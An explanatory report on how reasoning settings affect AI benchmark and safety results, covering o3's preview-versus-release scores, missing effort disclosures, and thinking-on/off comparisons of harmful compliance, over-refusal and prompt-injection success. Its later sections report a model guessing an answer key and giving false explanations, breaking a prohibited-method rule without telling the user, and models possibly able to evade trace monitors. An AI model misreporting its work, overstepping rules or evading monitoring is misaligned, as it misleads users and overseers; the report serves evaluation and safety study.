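The best-known case of confusion between variants involves o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. At the announcement, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, when most rival models scored around 2%. The announcement also included o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% in two tests on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, on which GPT-4o had reached 5%.

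The higher ARC-AGI-1 score took far more computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the first test and 1,024 in the second, at an estimated cost per puzzle of $26 and $4,560. Both tests used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). ARC Prize then tested the released model on ARC-AGI-1 and got 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven missing answers as wrong, so it could have been at most 60%.

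| | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low) and 53% (medium) |
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, tested by OpenAI | About 10%, tested by Epoch AI |
| Model | Text only | A different model, tuned for chat and products, that also accepts images |
| Computation | More than the released model offers | Three effort levels |
| Training on ARC-AGI-1 | Included 75% of the public training puzzles | No direct training, but some exposure is likely |
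| FrontierMath problems | Probably an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models were different. Both ARC-AGI-1 tests used the same kind of private puzzle set, so a change of questions is unlikely to explain that drop. The model, the computation and the training data changed together, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's FrontierMath score may differ because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computation or different problems. The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the later set contained all 180, and the released o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%.

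The labels added to the confusion. In December, "low compute" meant 6 attempts per puzzle with the preview model. In April, "low" was an effort level on the released model. The 76% and 41% scores were both labeled "low", but they came from unrelated settings. OpenAI (2025) ran the evaluations for its release announcement at high effort, the level at which ARC Prize couldn't get enough answers for a reliable score.

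It is a mistake to quote the preview's scores as if they were for the product later released under the same name. Nothing here shows that the December results were false. ARC Prize published the number of attempts and the cost from the start, and it added a note to the old post when the released model turned out to be different.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared successive versions of the announcement and found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering restoring the lower figure. The announcement also had a note that scores were "the maximum at any effort", so two scores in the same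 chart could come from different effort levels.

### Most studies don't report the reasoning setting

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models. Among those on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, although providers can change a model or its defaults without changing its name.

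They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. To show the danger without singling out a real paper, they imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small direct-answer model, with no tools. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

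Many papers test models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of ability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But this figure relies heavily on estimated test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. The counts of missing settings don't depend on these estimates, but they measure how often readers lack information, not how often the conclusions are wrong.

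Smaller reviews found similar omissions:

- **Cancer care:** *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that 3 of 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature.
- **Radiology:** *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that 2 of 36 studies of question answering and recommendations mentioned temperature, and 10 asked the same question more than once.
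- **Computer security:** *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found 53 papers that didn't identify the model precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test.

These reviews didn't count reasoning settings, but a study that omits the temperature or the model version seems unlikely to report the effort level.

The program used to run an open model can also affect its scores. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one distilled reasoning model in five such programs and found that its GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points. They also examined 9,018 papers that used locally run models. Among those that released no code, about 36% named the program.

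Some studies report their settings, which lets readers judge the results. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested eight models on selecting relevant papers. Six ran at low reasoning effort, one at medium and one at high. The researchers chose low effort because earlier work had found little benefit from more, but they note that this evidence predates the models they tested. They advise reading the low-effort results as a lower bound, which is reasonable but not certain, since extra reasoning sometimes lowers scores.

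### A reporting line for every score

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such studies, called VERSIO-AI. ARC Prize already publishes a configuration for each model it tests, with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and ARC Prize promises to explain why if it leaves out a level. For the errors in this section, seven items cover most of what a reader needs:

| Item | Error it can reveal |
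|---|---|
| Exact version and provider | A preview, a redirected request or a name that now points to a newer model |
| Effort requested and effort applied | A default, a replaced level or an ignored "none" |
| Token limit, and whether it includes the trace | A limit copied from a direct-answer test |
| Trace handling | An answer taken from the trace, or earlier traces dropped in a task with several turns |
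| Tokens used | Two labels that produced the same amount of reasoning |
| Truncation rate and how cut-off replies were scored | A score that reflects the limit |
| Date of the test | A default or model that the provider has since changed |

The effort applied is the hardest item to establish, because a provider may change the level without saying so in its reply. The tester may have to rely on the documentation and token counts. Verma recommends the median and a high percentile for tokens used, since an average can hide a group of very long replies.

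Here is the line for an invented run of 200 mathematics problems:

> DeepSeek V4 Pro (deepseek-v4-pro), tested on DeepSeek's own service on 24 November 2026, scored 142 of 200 (71%). Low effort was requested, but high effort was applied. The trace and answer shared a limit of 32,768 tokens. Median use was 9,800 tokens, and the 90th percentile was 27,500. Fourteen of the 200 responses (7%) were truncated and scored as wrong. Each test was a single turn, and the trace was stored separately and not graded.

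This line shows that the score is for high effort, although the tester asked for low. If all 14 cut-off replies had finished and been right, the score would have been 78%.

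## Do safety tests give the same results with reasoning on and off?

Safety tests often give different results with reasoning on and off, and the difference can go either way. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, turning thinking on cut the share of successful attacks from 17.4% to 7.0%. In a web browser, turning thinking on raised the share from 17.8% to 31.5%. Safety scores, like mathematics scores, therefore need to be reported with the reasoning setting used.

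### Better judgement, but also a more capable answer

A model can use its reasoning trace to work out what a request is for and which rule applies. Some developers train models to do this. For example, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

Reasoning can also make a model's harmful answers more likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. With reasoning off, it helps with 40, and 10 of its answers would work. With reasoning on, it helps with only 20, but 15 of its answers would work. Its refusal rate rises from 96% to 98%, yet it gives 50% more usable harmful answers.

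A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Reasoning clearly improves safety only if it reduces either over-refusal or compliance with harmful requests without increasing the other.

### Harmful and harmless requests

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives one of the clearest matched comparisons of reasoning on and off. The comparison uses 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts in English, written to be harder than the company's usual set. Anthropic labels the results "default" and "extended thinking" and doesn't state an effort level. The table gives the error rates in percent.

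| Model | Harmful replies, thinking off → on | Over-refusals, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87 → 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56 → 1.65 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95 → 1.81 | 7.15 → 4.87 |

Thinking reduced over-refusal in all four models. With thinking on, the two Opus models also gave fewer harmful replies, and Sonnet gave slightly more, though the difference is within the margin of error. Haiku gave almost twice as many, so testing it only in its default mode, with thinking off, would have missed this increase.

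Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 no longer reported the modes separately on this kind of test. Through the API, 96.34% of replies to harmful requests were harmless and the over-refusal rate was 0.09%, but both figures combine runs with and without thinking. An average of 96.3% could come from similar scores in both modes, or from 98.3% in one and 94.3% in the other.

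The card also has thinking-only results from the Claude.ai chat service, where 98.54% of replies to harmful requests were harmless and over-refusal was 0.47%. The difference doesn't measure the effect of thinking, because the chat service also adds a system prompt with safety instructions. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks, averaged over both modes, while Claude Mythos 5 refused 85.71% with thinking only.

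OpenAI's published figures are less informative about the effect of turning reasoning on or off. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's development, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests involving attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rates are for different models, and OpenAI doesn't give an effort level for either.

### Instructions hidden in documents

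In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a web page, email or other text to make an agent that reads it do something its user never asked for, such as sending private files to a stranger. For Opus 5 and two other models, Anthropic reports the percentage of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and with it off, without the extra safeguards its products use. The attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 at each of 129 browser scenarios.

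| Task | Opus 5, thinking off → on | Opus 4.8, thinking off → on | Sonnet 5, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.41 → 0.56 | 17.44 → 7.03 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| Computer use | 0.39 → 0.54 | 6.21 → 7.14 | 6.04 → 2.25 |
| Browser | 4.30 → 3.70 | 17.8 → 31.5 | 1.01 → 0.93 |

Opus 5's differences are too small to mean much. In computer use, about 15 attempts out of 2,800 succeeded instead of 11, all in one scenario. Opus 4.8's differences are much larger. They also appear in the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack, which fell from 38 to 23 of 40 in coding and rose from 60 to 81 of 129 in the browser.

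Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar split in Anthropic's February card. With thinking on, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding but rose from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of thinking in one setting and assume it holds in another, though these results don't show why the kind of task matters.

In the February card, Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic couldn't find the cause because it couldn't see the test scenarios or the model's replies. Its other tests of Opus 4.6 didn't show the pattern. Anthropic also says thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, which may be true on this benchmark but isn't true of Sonnet 4.5 in computer use.

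The Opus 5 card reports results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark in which every model ran with thinking on. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol to such attacks.

Safeguards outside the model can remove the difference between results with reasoning on and off. When Anthropic added software that checks incoming text and blocks dangerous actions, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser fell to 0.08% in both modes.

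### Open models tested in both modes

Independent researchers can run the same comparison on open models. Studies from 2025 found that R1-type models refused harmful requests less reliably than ordinary chat models, but the models they compared usually differed in training as well as reasoning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues avoided this problem by switching thinking on and off in four sizes of Qwen3. An AI judge graded the final answers to harmful requests from public benchmarks.

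| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Change on prompts answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The rate rose at every size, though the rise for the largest model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Latif and colleagues didn't test Qwen3 on harmless requests, so part of the rise could come from a general tendency to refuse less.

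*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, generating 32 replies per prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority decision to help or refuse was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts. When the decision changed, thinking mostly moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning towards helping, with harmful and harmless requests alike, and moved gpt-oss-20b towards refusing. With thinking on, none of the four got better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

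Absolute rates of unsafe answers depend heavily on the prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 20.0% of harmful requests in the test by Latif and colleagues. It complied with 86.9% in the test by Ri and colleagues, who chose harder requests and used different judges. The change between modes is more informative than the absolute rates.

Ri and colleagues also found that the decision to refuse or comply is largely predictable before the model has written any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95 at separating later refusals from later compliance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once a model had written the first fifth of a trace, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards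 refusal and towards helping, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

This is good evidence that these models deliberate less about safety than their traces suggest. But turning thinking on still changed the decision for up to 30% of prompts, and the finding may not hold for larger models. Both Opus models in Anthropic's February card improved on both error rates. This may be because their safety training differed, but their tests also used different prompts.

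Safety fixes also need testing for both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning trace cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its over-refusal rate from 21.2% to 49.1%. Latif and colleagues retrained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, on 30 prompts and reduced its unsafe outputs from 15.4% to 9.9%, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. They acknowledge that over-refusal still needs a separate test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from refusing more often.

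### An unsafe trace can precede a safe answer

A model may work out part of a harmful answer in its reasoning trace and then refuse. If the service hides the trace, the user sees only the refusal. With an open model, the user can read the whole trace, so the refusal doesn't withhold the harmful part. A model may also mention a danger while deciding whether to help, so a judge has to check whether the trace gives usable instructions.

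The studies graded different parts of the output:

| Source | What it graded |
|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues, Qwen3 comparison | The answer alone, and separately whether the trace or the answer was unsafe |
| Latif and colleagues, retraining | The complete output, and separately the answer |
| Ri and colleagues | The final answer |
| Anthropic, harmful requests | Whether the response assisted the harm |
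| Anthropic, prompt injection | Whether the attack succeeded |

Thinking mode looked less safe when the trace was counted as well as the answer. Across the four Qwen3 models, the rate of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points higher with thinking on, for prompts answered in both modes, while the rate of outputs with an unsafe trace or answer was 5.2 to 13.4 points higher. Some of the extra increase is built into the second measure, because a reply without a trace has only one part that can be unsafe. That measure is still the right one for an open model whose users see the trace, but the answer-only rate is better for comparing the model's decisions in the two modes.

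Other 2026 papers also differ in whether they examine the final answer or the reasoning trace. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which studies hybrid models that accept images, defines both error rates by the final answer in each mode. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) labels segments of the trace as harmful, safe, neutral or questioning, and compares how common each label is in safe and unsafe responses.

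Safety tests need to count missing answers separately from safe and unsafe ones. In one benchmark, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model hadn't refused those prompts. A tight token limit could make thinking mode look safer in the same way, by cutting the model off before it gives a final answer.

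### What a readable trace adds

A trace can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the final answer. The Opus 5 card includes several cases from training and internal use. In one, the model calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, saw that this wasn't an option, and tried to guess the answer key. Its reply gave a calculation leading to about 3,600. In another, the model described its answer to a visual puzzle as a guess from familiarity in the trace, but claimed in the reply that it had checked how the pattern would fold.

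A grader who saw only the replies could mark the answers right or wrong but couldn't tell that the explanations were false. A grader can also use the trace to see whether a model broke a rule by mistake. In one case, Opus 5 fetched a web page by a method its instructions prohibited. The model quoted the rule in its trace and argued that it didn't apply, and it didn't tell the user what it had done.

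With reasoning off, a monitor that reads reasoning traces has little to read, so a finding that it detects misconduct with reasoning on doesn't carry over to direct answers.

### What a trace can leave out

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that the user favoured it. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

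The absence of a hint from a reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of using a hint and mentions the hints it uses 25% of the time. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the model used it falls only to 43% (0.375 / 0.875). An explicit mention is much stronger evidence that the model used the hint, though the hint may still not have decided the answer.

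Both models are now old, and newer evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports that unfaithful thinking was less common in Opus 5 than in earlier models, but illegible thinking was more common than in Opus 4.8. Tests also found cases where Opus 5's internal activity represented that a grader might be judging it, although the model did not write this down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the models best able to control what appears in their thinking. Anthropic treats this, together with the model's success at covert side tasks, as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

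OpenAI wants to keep traces useful for monitoring but says its findings on Astra show the need for audits that don't rely on traces. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures in the alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Astra's scores on answer-only tests are another reason for caution, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning depends less on putting important steps in the trace.

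### Which setting to test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Someone seeking that help can choose the reasoning setting, so testers should use the strongest one available to users, even if only programmers can access it. A low score at the default setting is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the Rails test, for example, jumped at max effort.

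A model doesn't always perform best at its highest effort setting. Some outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it overthought and did worse at higher effort levels. For these tests, it is therefore better to compare models at their best-performing settings than to rely on a single run at max effort.

Testers also have to separate inability from refusal. To measure capability, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have reduced safety training. On two simulated political influence campaigns, the helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32, while the released model refused to take part, which shows its behaviour rather than its capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and Anthropic likewise tests either the version with fewer safeguards or the one the public gets, depending on what it wants to measure.

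Tests of ordinary behaviour should cover the settings people use, starting with the default. If 80% of coding sessions with Opus 4.8 had thinking on and 20% had it off, the attack success rates above would give a weighted average of 9.1%. Testing only with thinking on would give 7.0% and miss the much higher rate with thinking off. Testers should also include the product's safeguards, since the model may behave very differently without them.

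An average is less suitable for harmful requests, because the requester can switch to whichever mode refuses less. Haiku 4.5 gave harmful replies to 1.38% of the harder prompts on average across both modes, but to 1.81% with thinking on. With prompt injection, the attacker usually can't control the victim's settings, so the weighted average is a reasonable estimate of ordinary risk as long as the tester also reports the rate for each mode.
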